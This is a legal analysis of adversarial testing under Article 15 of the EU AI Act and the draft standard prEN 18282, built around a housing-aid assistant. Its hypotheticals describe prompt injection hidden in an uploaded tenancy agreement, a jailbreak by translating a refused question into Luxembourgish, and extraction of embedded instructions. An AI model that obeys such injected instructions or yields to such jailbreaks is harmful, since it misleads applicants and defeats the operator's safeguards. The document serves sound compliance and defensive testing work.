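# Adversarial Testing under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, Including Multilingual Jailbreaks

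## What Article 15 requires and whether it covers jailbreaks

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply on different dates. The Act bans a few practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems, regulates the general-purpose models that many products run on, and reserves its most detailed product rules for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, is one of those product rules. It is the starting point for determining whether a company must attack its own AI system before selling it, and how well the system must withstand attacks.

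Two annexes determine which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and elections. A system for one of these uses is high-risk unless it meets the conditions in Article 6(3) for systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider who relies on this exemption must document why the system qualifies. Annex I lists European product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is either a product covered by one of these laws or a safety component of one, and the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

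Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The organisation that uses the system in its own work is the deployer. For example, a software company might sell town councils a language-model assistant that handles applications for housing aid. Applicants ask it questions and upload documents through a chat window on the town's website. The assistant drafts an eligibility assessment, which a caseworker reads and signs. The company is the provider and the town is the deployer. The system falls under Annex III because it helps decide who receives a public benefit. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), chose an aid-granting system as one of two cases for its non-binding guide to Article 15's cybersecurity rules, partly because an attack on such a system could hurt people at risk of social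 exclusion.

### The five paragraphs

Under Article 15(1), providers must design and develop high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. It sets no number or scale for that level. The full text is on the European Commission's *Article 15* page.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, working with metrology and benchmarking bodies. This is a soft duty, and its wording covers accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics" but does not mention cybersecurity. If resistance to attack counts as cybersecurity, the only paragraph about benchmarks covers it only as one of these "other" metrics.

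Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It also omits robustness and cybersecurity, but Article 13, which governs those instructions, requires the provider to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system.

Paragraph 4 covers robustness and requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Permitted measures include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs.

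Paragraph 5 is the cybersecurity rule. High-risk systems must be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" through the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The technical solutions have to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control five kinds of threat that are peculiar to AI:

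- Data poisoning is manipulation of the training data. Somebody slips false past cases into the housing records, and the assistant learns to reject applicants from one district.
- Model poisoning, in the Act's wording, is manipulation of pre-trained components used in training. The company downloads a ready-made model that somebody has already tampered with. AESIA's description puts more weight on tampering while a model receives an update, or while many devices train it jointly.
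- Adversarial examples, or model evasion, are inputs that an attacker designs to make the model err. An applicant alters a scanned payslip so slightly that the caseworker notices nothing, yet the model reads a lower income.
- Confidentiality attacks extract what should stay private. An attacker questions the assistant until it becomes clear whether a certain person's file was in the training data, or until the answers suffice to build a copy of the model.
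- Model flaws stand last in the list, without any explanation. A flaw is a condition and the other four are things an attacker does, so the phrase fits its own sentence badly. AESIA has in mind defects in the model, or errors in how a developer integrated it, that third parties can exploit.

The Act's list of attacks is open because it uses the verb "include". AESIA adds attacks that read a system's secrets from its power consumption or response times, attacks through the supply chain, and attacks that overload the system, and it warns that its own list is not exhaustive. The law firm Lewis Silkin complains that the Act does little to explain the threats it names or to indicate what would be appropriate against them, which is a fair criticism of the article's text.

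Article 15 does not use the terms "jailbreak" or "prompt injection", though both matter for language models. A jailbreak is input that gets a language model to produce what its safety rules exist to prevent. For example, an applicant might talk the housing assistant into explaining which answers trigger a fraud check after it has refused to do so. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in the input, or in a document the system reads, that the model follows against the operator's intent. An applicant could hide an instruction to mark the file as eligible in an uploaded tenancy agreement. Article 15 does not use the word "language" either, although the EU publishes the Act in 24 languages.

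### Where the duty to test comes from

Article 15 does not use the term "adversarial testing", which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, as an attacker would. The Act uses the term in Article 55, which applies to the most capable general-purpose models. The duty to test high-risk systems is in Article 9, on risk management, so a reader has to combine Articles 9 and 15 to find a duty to test them adversarially.

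Paragraphs 6 to 8 of the European Commission's *Article 9* text contain the testing rules. Providers must test high-risk systems to find the most suitable risk management measures. The testing must ensure that the systems perform consistently for their intended purpose and comply with the requirements "set out in this Section", which runs from Article 8 to Article 15. Article 15(5) requires resilience against attack, and Article 9(6) requires tests that ensure compliance with Article 15, so the direct inference is that some of those tests have to involve attacks. Article 9(8) also requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". A code review produces neither, so it would be hard for a provider to argue that strict access control and a careful code review prove resilience better than simulated attacks do.

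The same paragraph requires providers to test during development as appropriate, and in every case before they place the system on the market or put it into service. Before testing, they must set metrics and thresholds that suit the system's intended purpose, so they cannot choose a threshold to fit the results.

The obvious metric for attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. A probabilistic threshold could then require a true success rate below 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, this chance drops below 5% at 299 attempts, so a provider who runs 299 attempts without a success can claim to meet the threshold. A provider who runs 50 without a success can only claim a rate below about 6% at the same confidence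 level.

Such a number holds only for the attacks in the test set, because real attackers do not draw attempts at random; they change their approach after a refusal. A clean result in English is also no evidence about Maltese. To make the 1% claim separately for each of the Union's 24 official languages, a provider would need 7,176 attempts without a success. Neither Article 9 nor Article 15 settles whether a provider has to do this. The argument that it does can draw on the system's "intended purpose", the "presumable context" of its use in Article 9(5), and the duty in Article 9(9) to consider minors and other vulnerable groups. These provisions give fairly strong support when the company sells an assistant to a town where a fifth of the applicants write in Portuguese. They give weaker support for testing languages that only an attacker would choose, so the argument there has to come from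 Article 15(5) or the rule on misuse.

That rule is Article 9(2)(b), which requires providers to estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in normal use and "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 9(5) makes it implausible that providers could evaluate misuse risks without acting on them. It requires the elimination or reduction, as far as technically feasible, of the risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". A literal reading of Article 9(2)(d) could suggest otherwise, because it requires risk management measures for the risks identified under point (a), which concerns use in line with the intended purpose, and does not mention point (b). Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through development, design or adequate technical information.

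Many providers of high-risk systems will not have trained the language model their product is built on. Jailbreak testing works better with some access to the model and knowledge of where it has failed before, and the model's supplier often has both. Article 25(4) requires the provider and supplier to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model.

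### The dates, and what the 2026 amendment left alone

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Section 2, which includes Article 15, will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2028.

The legislators gave the reason that the standards and authorities were late. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission then cites them in the Official Journal. A provider who follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities must assume the system meets the requirement the standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. A provider may take another route but then has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.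 Because "appropriate" is such a vague requirement, most companies will want to follow the standard. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is a draft.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 9 or Article 15. Its list of changes skips from Article 6 to Article 10, then continues to Articles 11 and 17. However, several of its changes to other provisions alter what Article 15 will mean in practice.

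The most important new provision for attacks is Article 42(3), which covers AI systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements. If such a system meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law, authorities must deem it to comply with the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A provider can thus satisfy Article 15(5) through the Cyber Resilience Act. According to the recitals, this restates a rule already in that act and leaves the interplay between the two laws unchanged. According to the European Commission's *Recital 77* page, the risk assessment should then cover attempts by "unauthorised third parties", a phrase Article 15(5) also uses, to alter the system, including AI-specific weaknesses such as data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

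Article 15 may apply less fully to AI systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 that can limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. For most purposes, the Act, including Article 15, no longer applies directly to machinery, because the legislators moved the Machinery Regulation to the part of Annex I where sectoral law has to take over the requirements.

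Article 111(2) exempts a system that was already on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as a significant change, though it is hard to call a design unchanged when the component that writes every answer is new. The housing assistant's exemption is more limited, because providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

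### Accident and attack

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, 2025) compares the terms in Article 15 with those used in machine learning research, where "robustness" commonly covers both natural disturbances and deliberate manipulation. In their interpretation, the Act separates the two. Robustness under Article 15(4) concerns unintentional causes of failure, such as noise, faults and unexpected input, while cybersecurity under Article 15(5) concerns deliberate attempts to cause failure. On this reading, what researchers call "adversarial robustness" falls under cybersecurity in the Act.

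The text supports this division. Article 15(4) lists errors, faults and inconsistencies that may occur in a system, while Article 15(5) lists attempts and attacks by people. The division also matters because the two paragraphs set different standards. Nolte and colleagues note that Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient".

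It is unclear which of the two standards is stricter. "As resilient as possible" might require a provider to do everything technically achievable, or it might only mean that perfection is out of reach. "Resilient" has no qualifier, so it looks like a duty to achieve a result. Read literally, that duty would keep every language model out of every high-risk use, because nobody has shown one that withstands all attacks. But the following sentence, on solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1) both support a proportionate reading. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks systems already on the market, would probably treat the two standards much the same in most cases. A provider with a weak result might still prefer to argue under "as resilient as possible".

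Nolte and colleagues also stress the difference between a system and a model. Article 15 applies to the AI system, which in the housing example includes the chat window, the login, the input and output filters, the document reader and the caseworker's signature. Research on attacks mostly examines the model alone, so neither good nor bad results carry over to the system. A filter may catch the output of a model that was jailbroken in the laboratory, and a model that did well there may fail once a developer connects it to a document reader that feeds it text from strangers. Article 15(5) refers to both systems and models, since its general duty covers systems but it defines adversarial examples as inputs meant to cause "the AI model" to make a mistake. Because the general duty comes first and the list of threats supports it, a provider should test the complete system as sold and treat tests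 on the model alone as supporting evidence.

The Act does not define "AI-specific" vulnerabilities, and the three researchers propose a replacement test to identify them. Under this test, a vulnerability is AI-specific if it would disappear when a component without AI replaced the AI model. Otherwise, it belongs to ordinary IT security. A stolen administrator password is an ordinary vulnerability because it works just as well against a rule-based form processor. Data poisoning is AI-specific because it has no effect on a program that never trained on data.

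The test gives clear answers for most of the list, but its answer for prompt injection is unclear. Software has long had the problem of mistaking data for commands, and a badly written database program will also execute a hostile instruction typed into a form field. Whether the weakness "disappears" therefore depends on which replacement one imagines. This matters little, because the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers the exploitation of any system vulnerability, and the AI-specific list only adds particular measures.

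### Which attack type a jailbreak would be

Nolte and colleagues classify jailbreaks under cybersecurity because, in their division, a person who jailbreaks a system is trying to defeat it. The Act's closest wording is in Recital 115, which includes "circumvention of safety measures" among the things that cybersecurity protection should consider. That recital concerns general-purpose models with systemic risk, not high-risk systems, so it is good evidence of how the legislators use the word "cybersecurity" but weaker evidence of what Article 15(5) requires.

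Of the five types, a jailbreak is closest to an adversarial example, which is an input designed to cause the model to make a mistake. Whether a jailbroken model makes a mistake depends on whose standard applies, since it may understand the request and fulfil it competently. If the provider built the assistant to keep the fraud-check criteria secret, revealing them is an error by the provider's specification. A jailbreak also fits "model flaws" if one accepts AESIA's interpretation, which refers to exploitable defects. If neither type fits, the opening duty in Article 15(5) still covers attempts to alter a system's outputs.

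Prompt injection fits Article 15 more easily. The applicant who hides an instruction in a tenancy agreement has designed an input to cause a wrong assessment, and works for neither the company nor the town.

### The authorised user

Article 15(5) protects against "unauthorised third parties", but jailbreaks often come from people with valid accounts. For example, one of the town's caseworkers who is entitled to use the assistant might get it to sort applicants by presumed religion, which its safety rules forbid. It is unclear whether that caseworker is an unauthorised third party, and Nolte and colleagues do not address the question.

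On the narrow reading, "unauthorised" suggests somebody without permission to be in the system, and "third" suggests somebody other than the provider and the deployer. A caseworker has permission and acts for the deployer, so would not be an unauthorised third party on this reading. The recitals also suggest an outsider. The official wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 76* refers to "malicious third parties" rather than "unauthorised" ones, and a recital in the European Union's amending regulation of 2026 lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the high-risk rules address.

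The amending regulation also supports this side. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Both bans can reach a system built for other purposes if its safeguards are inadequate. Under the new Article 5(1a), those safeguards are assessed in the light of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the explanatory recital expressly says includes getting round them without significant technical modification. So when the legislators wanted providers to answer for users who defeat safety measures, they used the language of misuse, as in Article 9, rather than the language of attack. The new rule concerns only these two prohibited practices and does not govern Article 15, but it does show that the drafters had wording available to cover users who bypass safeguards.

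Supporters of the broad reading can reply that authorisation covers particular acts, not everything a person does. The caseworker's account authorises assessing applications, but nobody authorised removing the safety rules. The word "third" is also ambiguous. Article 15 places the duty on the provider, and from the provider's perspective, a customer's staff are third parties.

Their best argument comes from the list of threats in Article 15(5). Adversarial examples are inputs, and most deployed systems accept inputs only from people who have been given access. AESIA observes that attackers most commonly copy a model by interacting with the system. If Article 15(5) did not cover people with valid accounts, it would exclude a large share of the attacks it lists. It is hard to believe that the legislators meant to cover model evasion only when the attacker had first gained unauthorized access.

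The two readings do not disagree about everybody. Much depends on who is typing:

| Person | Permission | Under Article 15(5)? | Other provisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider with a stolen caseworker login | None | Yes, on either reading | None needed |
| Applicant who hides instructions in an upload | May upload documents | Very probably: outside both company and town, and nobody allowed the manipulation | Article 9(2)(b) |
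| Applicant who jailbreaks the chat window | May ask questions | Probably, for the same reason | Article 9(2)(b) |
| Caseworker who jailbreaks the assistant | May use the whole assistant | Open | Article 9(2)(b), perhaps Article 15(4) |
| Town that orders the jailbreak | Is the deployer | Hardly | Article 9(2)(b), and the town's own duties as deployer |

The broad reading is clearly the better one as applied to the applicants. They are third parties under any definition, and only a very minimal notion of authorisation would cover an attempt to manipulate the outcome of one's own case. Whether the caseworker is also a third party is a toss-up. The argument from the list is strong, but it works nearly as well if "third parties" extends only as far as members of the public, and that reading leaves the word "third" some meaning.

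Under the narrow reading, a provider still has to run the tests. A caseworker trying to get round a safety rule is clearly foreseeable misuse, so Article 9(2)(b) requires the provider to evaluate the risk, and Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable. Article 15(4) might also apply. It covers inconsistencies that arise from "interaction with natural persons" and contains nothing about the person's intentions. Nolte and colleagues' division would exclude deliberate manipulation from Article 15(4), but if Article 15(5) does not cover the caseworker because they are not an outsider, a court might well prefer to stretch Article 15(4) rather than leave a gap.

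The classification of caseworker jailbreaks affects the legal route by which a provider proves compliance. Meeting a harmonised cybersecurity standard brings a presumption of conformity with the cybersecurity requirement only, as does compliance through the Cyber Resilience Act under the new Article 42(3). If caseworker jailbreaks belong to cybersecurity, either route covers them. If they belong to risk management or robustness, neither does, and the provider has to defend its own thresholds and judgement of acceptable risk. The narrow reading could therefore be more work for industry, although it looks lighter.

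No court has ruled on this question, because Article 15 does not apply yet. The Commission could settle most of it sooner by including one sentence on account holders in the guidelines that Article 96(1)(a) directs it to issue on the application of Articles 8 to 15.

### A mixed-language question and a translated jailbreak

Consider a town in Luxembourg where the assistant receives two messages on the same day.

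In the first case, an applicant describes her household in French with Luxembourgish phrases, and the sentence about her second child is in Luxembourgish. The assistant misses it and drafts an assessment for a household of two, which puts her income above the limit. This is an inconsistency arising from the system's interaction with a natural person, not an attack, so Article 15(4) applies and the standard is "as resilient as possible". To test for this, the provider takes a set of applications in plain French, rewrites each as a realistic mixture of the two languages, and counts how often the eligibility result changes. The threshold, fixed beforehand under Article 9(8), might be that the result changes in fewer than 1% of the pairs. The provider can also use organisational measures, such as a rule that the assistant passes any message in more than one language to a human reader.

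The second message comes from an applicant who asked, in French, which answers lead to a fraud check, and was refused. He translates the question into Luxembourgish, a low-resource language (one with little available training text), and gets the list. He set out to defeat a safety rule, exploited a weakness in the system, and obtained output that the provider meant to prevent. Under Nolte and colleagues' division, this falls under Article 15(5). The test is also different. The provider collects requests that the assistant ought to refuse, has competent speakers translate them, and measures the attack success rate in each language. Having a person review doubtful messages helps less here, because the harm is done as soon as the answer appears.

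Both failures may have happened because the model learned Luxembourgish from less text than French. The legal difference is what the two people wanted, which the system has no access to. In a third message, an applicant with no bad intentions asks in her usual mixture of languages why her neighbour's application went faster. The assistant, whose privacy rule works in French, answers with details from the neighbour's file. This is a robustness failure under Article 15(4) because she wasn't attacking the system, although a confidentiality attack would seek the same information. If someone who had heard about the leak then asked the same question to get such details, that would be an attack under Article 15(5).

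A provider that files all its multilingual tests under a single heading, such as robustness or cybersecurity, will therefore misdescribe some of them. It is safer to record the language, the goal of the request and the role of the person asking separately for each test case. The same results can then support a robustness claim, a cybersecurity claim or an evaluation of foreseeable misuse, however the Commission or a court eventually interprets "unauthorised third parties".

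## The draft European cybersecurity standard for AI systems

The draft standard prEN 18282, on cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, is meant to settle much of what Article 15(5) leaves open. It was written at the Commission's request by JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, the associations in which national standards institutes write common European standards. In May 2026 CEN and CENELEC sent the draft to their members for a public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment and the institutes vote.

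The German standards institute sells the draft from 149.80 euros (DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). The free sample, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), contains the full table of contents, the introduction, the scope and part of the definitions, and ends on page 13. The requirements are in clauses 5 to 12, for which only the headings and page numbers are free, so anyone who has not bought the text can only infer what a provider would have to do. The page numbers show roughly how long each clause is, and a clause that starts and ends on one page cannot contain a detailed test protocol.

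### An appropriate level, without guarantees

The draft standard acknowledges in its introduction that nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risks to AI systems. It aims for an appropriate level of resilience and for measures proportionate to the risk, based on evidence and the state of the art. This supports the proportionate reading of "resilient" in Article 15(5) over the literal one.

The introduction also lets a provider replace a specific technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the substitute in the technical documentation, the file that shows how a high-risk system complies. The drafters allow this because AI security techniques are more mature for some types of system than for others. A provider could try to interpret this exception very broadly, for example by claiming that it could not find people to judge a test in Maltese. That claim looks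 weak, since the exception is meant for immature techniques and the provider would only need to hire two translators, but much would depend on the wording of clause 11.

The draft standard, prEN 18282, covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves ordinary IT security to other standards. Article 15(5) has no such limit, so a provider who fully followed the draft would still need other evidence of ordinary IT security, such as protection against the use of a stolen caseworker password.

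### From circumstances to tests

The headings of clauses 5 to 12 form a chain. Clause 5 describes the framework, and the provider then works through the steps. The housing assistant from Luxembourg shows how this might go:

1. **Circumstances (clause 6).** The provider describes the system's scope, its operating conditions and the assets that need protection. The drafters define circumstances as specific, short-term conditions that enable or shape risk, such as the rush of applications before a yearly deadline. Annex D, which is binding on anyone who claims to follow the standard, covers AI-specific assets. Here these might be the model, the fraud-check criteria and the applicants' files.
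2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The assistant might refuse less reliably in Luxembourgish than in French.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** An applicant might translate a question that the assistant has refused.
4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider estimates how likely and how harmful this would be, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and connects it to the measures in its general risk management.
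5. **Measures (clause 10).** For each of the five attack types in Article 15(5), the provider selects measures to prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control.
6. **Tests and records (clauses 11 and 12).** The provider tests the measures and documents every step.

Clauses 7 and 8 each have a subclause on links to the other steps, so a provider probably has to trace each measure back to a particular weakness and attack.

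No public part of the draft, including the headings, the four principles in the introduction and the published definitions, deals with which languages a provider should test. The closest passage in the sample is a note that indirect prompt injection mainly affects systems that process natural language and other content.

The paid clauses may go further. If they do not, the best place to bring in languages is the first step. Once a provider has recorded that a fifth of the applicants write in Portuguese, it would be hard to justify vulnerabilities, threats and tests that cover only French. But a provider that leaves languages out at the start could produce a consistent file that contains no Portuguese, and nothing in the headings would prevent this.

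The fourth step has a similar problem. The drafters define cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption from an incident, and add in a note based on an information security standard that threats could "cause harm to an organization". In the housing example, a leak mainly harms the neighbour whose file the assistant discloses, while the software company might lose very little. A provider that ranked risks by the damage to itself would rank them wrongly for the purposes of the Act, which protects health, safety and fundamental rights.

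The drafters mention those three interests in their introduction and define the unqualified term "risk" as the Act does. Clause 9 presumably corrects the problem by referring to the provider's general risk management. According to DIN's *AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on that subject, prEN 18228, is not for managing risks to organisations themselves.

### Where the definitions put a jailbreak

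The published definitions do not include "jailbreak". In the sample's cross-references, the next three numbers belong to "probability", "machine learning" and "measure", so there is probably no entry for "jailbreak" at its place in the alphabet either. A provider would have to classify jailbreaks under the draft's other terms.

The term "adversarial example" is a poor fit for a translated question. The drafters narrow the Act's term to an input with a small change that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, and illustrate it with artificial noise in an image. The altered payslip from the housing example fits this definition well, but translating a whole question from French into Luxembourgish is not a small change.

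"Direct prompt injection" fits better. The drafters use it for attacks in which someone gives the system crafted input containing instructions, to influence its behaviour contrary to its intended use. In the indirect form, the attacker hides the instructions in data that the system processes later, such as the uploaded tenancy agreement. "Model evasion" is also broad enough, because it covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs.

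These definitions bear on whether an account holder can be an "unauthorised third party". A note explains that direct prompt injection mainly affects systems that treat "user-provided inputs" as instructions, so the drafters evidently expect some attackers to be users. They also take foreseeable misuse into account in the introduction. But their definition of cybersecurity repeats the phrase "malicious third parties" from Recital 76. Overall, the draft gives the broad reading some support, but standards bodies have no power to interpret the Act, and the caseworker's position remains open.

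The definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting a system's embedded instructions, as well as inferring who was in the training data or copying the model. If the company wrote the fraud-check criteria into the assistant's instructions, the applicant who obtains them by prompting in Luxembourgish has carried out both a prompt injection and a confidentiality attack. The provider should label the test case as both, or each test team may assume that the other has covered it.

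### The tests in clause 11

Clause 11 takes up about three pages. Five of its headings correspond to types of attack test:

| Test | What the free sample shows | What the heading suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning resistance (11.4) | Poisoning includes tampering with data that the system retrieves during use | Insert false records and measure the change in output |
| Adversarial testing (11.5) | Definitions of evasion and both forms of prompt injection | Choose relevant attacks, design and run the test, state what the attacker knows |
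| Confidentiality (11.6) | Covers training data, model parameters and embedded instructions | Try to extract each of these |
| Model or algorithm exploitation (11.7) | Nothing beyond the heading | Look for usable defects, probably the "model flaws" of Article 15(5) |
| Composite and red-team testing (11.8) | Nothing beyond the heading | Combine attacks, with people acting as attackers |

The subclause before these (11.2) covers life-cycle triggers, which seems to mean events after which the provider has to test or retest. The housing assistant uses another company's language model, so testing after the sale matters at least as much as the pre-market testing under Article 9(8). If the supplier replaces the model, the old jailbreak results describe a model the assistant no longer uses. Adding a Portuguese interface would be another sensible trigger.

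Testers usually check for poisoning by adding a known share of false cases to a copy of the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results. A company that bought its language model cannot do this to the model, but it can run a similar test on the housing records that the assistant looks up. The drafters' wide definition of poisoning covers those records.

The draft has four subclauses on adversarial testing: general requirements, the identification of relevant attacks, test design and execution, and assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. They share two pages with other subclauses, so they probably set out principles, with little room for a catalogue of attacks or a minimum number of attempts per language. The provider would most likely choose the attacks itself, based on the threats it identified under clause 8.

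A test's result can depend heavily on what the attacker is assumed to know. Researchers commonly distinguish an attacker who can only use the system, one who also knows something about its design, and one who has the model's internal parameters and can compute inputs that make it fail. If the company built its assistant on a model that anybody can download, an attacker can practise on a private copy and then try the successful inputs on the town's website. A test that assumed the attacker knew nothing about the model would make such a system look safer than it is. A realistic test also has to assume that the applicant in Luxembourg speaks Luxembourgish, even if nobody on the test team does.

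Red-team testers attack the system freely and adapt to its refusals, so their work is a good complement to a fixed run of 299 attempts. Their results are hard to convert into a rate, however, because the attempts depend on one another.

The last subclause, on acceptance criteria (11.9), matters most to a provider who wants to know what result is good enough. In the scope, the drafters promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves its goal. These could be thresholds, or only a requirement that providers set their own thresholds and keep to them. The page count suggests the second, since acceptance criteria share one page with exploitation tests, red-team tests and the beginning of clause 12.

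Similarly, the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels, according to DIN's summary. It would also make little sense to apply one acceptable attack success rate to tumour detectors, recruitment tools and border controls. Providers will probably have to set their own threshold and justify it to whoever assesses the system.

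### Generative models and documentation

Clause 10.6 covers threats related to generative AI models, including large language models. The five preceding subclauses, one for each attack type in Article 15(5), run to two or three pages each and treat prevention, detection, response, resolution and control separately. Clause 10.6 has no subdivisions and, according to the contents list in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shares a single page with the start of clause 11.

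No heading in clause 11 corresponds to clause 10.6. The drafters may think the general measures already apply to language models and 10.6 only adds to them, which is a reasonable way to organise a standard for all kinds of AI. But the provider of a chat assistant, whose main threats are jailbreaks and prompt injection, would have to spread its evidence over adversarial, confidentiality and red-team testing.

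Clause 12 follows the same sequence as the rest of the document, with separate subclauses on documenting circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures together with testing, and instructions for use. The subclause on instructions for use fits the duty in Article 13 to tell deployers what level of cybersecurity the provider tested for.

This could reveal that a language was not tested, for example if the record of circumstances mentions Portuguese-speaking applicants but the test record contains only French. Providers also have to justify any alternative measure in the technical documentation, so a provider who skipped a test as unattainable would have to explain why in writing.

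### The 2026 enquiry and the present status

The enquiry began on 7 May 2026 and was due to end on 6 July, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry, *Artificial intelligence* (ISS, 2026). DIN accepted German comments until 15 July. As of early December 2026, neither the ISS nor the DIN entry gives the outcome of the vote, and StandICT.eu's online catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, still lists the document as a draft (prEN). In June, iTeh Standards' sales page, *prEN 18282* (2026), gave 12 January 2027 as the planned publication date.

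European standards normally go through a second, formal vote after the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that the two bodies decided in October 2025 to speed up their AI standards. If the enquiry result is positive and the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version, so the May draft could become the standard with few changes. Even if several institutes objected that the draft lacks a rule on languages, that rule might have to wait for a second edition.

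CEN and CENELEC call this measure exceptional and temporary. They had reason to hurry, having missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the standards and a later one in August 2025, according to a European Parliament research note reported in the Cypriot newspaper Politis (*Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*). The process has also been criticised for its secrecy. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent.

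The European Commission explains in its request to the standards bodies that a published standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, and only for the requirements that the standard, or the cited part of it, covers. The Commission reviews each standard after publication. Without this review, private associations could decide by themselves what satisfies a European law. Until prEN 18282 is cited in the Official Journal, a provider can use it only as a guide to good practice. The drafters warn readers not to refer to the draft as a European Standard.

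Only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed this route for the AI Act. It passed its vote in June 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption covers Article 17, the duty to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) says that EN 18286 also addresses cybersecurity measures, but a provider cannot use it to claim a presumption under Article 15.

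About two and a half months passed between the announcement of EN 18286 and its citation. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it, the presumption of conformity would be available in spring 2027, well before Article 15 applies to Annex III systems on 2 December. This estimate relies on a single precedent and a planned date, and the programme has missed its deadlines before.

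### Accuracy and robustness have moved

Work on the rest of Article 15 is much further behind. Accuracy and robustness used to share part 2 of prEN 18229, a series of drafts on the trustworthiness of AI. That is how an older project page, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, still describes part 2. A data sheet from July 2026 on Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), gives the subject of part 2 as transparency. DIN has added to the confusion by keeping "Accuracy and robustness" in the title of its newer entry, above an abstract that is entirely about transparency. The two older subjects now have parts of their own:

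| Part of prEN 18229 | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Enquiry draft, 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency, formerly accuracy and robustness | DIN lists a draft for January 2027 |
| 3 | Human oversight | DIN draft, September 2026 |
| 4 | Accuracy | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |
| 5 | Robustness | Project begun on 4 August 2026 |

The new start in August affects some of the multilingual tests. The mixed-language application from Luxembourg falls under part 5, for which DIN lists a title and a starting date but no abstract. The translated jailbreak falls under prEN 18282, which is several stages ahead. For a year or more, providers may therefore have a standard that covers the attack but none that covers errors no attacker caused.

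Both kinds of test depend on risk management, whose draft standard, prEN 18228, is somewhere between the two. DIN reissued the draft in German and English and took comments until 11 November 2026.

### ETSI's security baseline

ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, has already finished a standard on AI security, EN 304 223. It contains 13 principles for the secure design, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement of AI systems. It covers systems based on deep neural networks, including generative AI, and addresses data poisoning and indirect prompt injection, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). It is based partly on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

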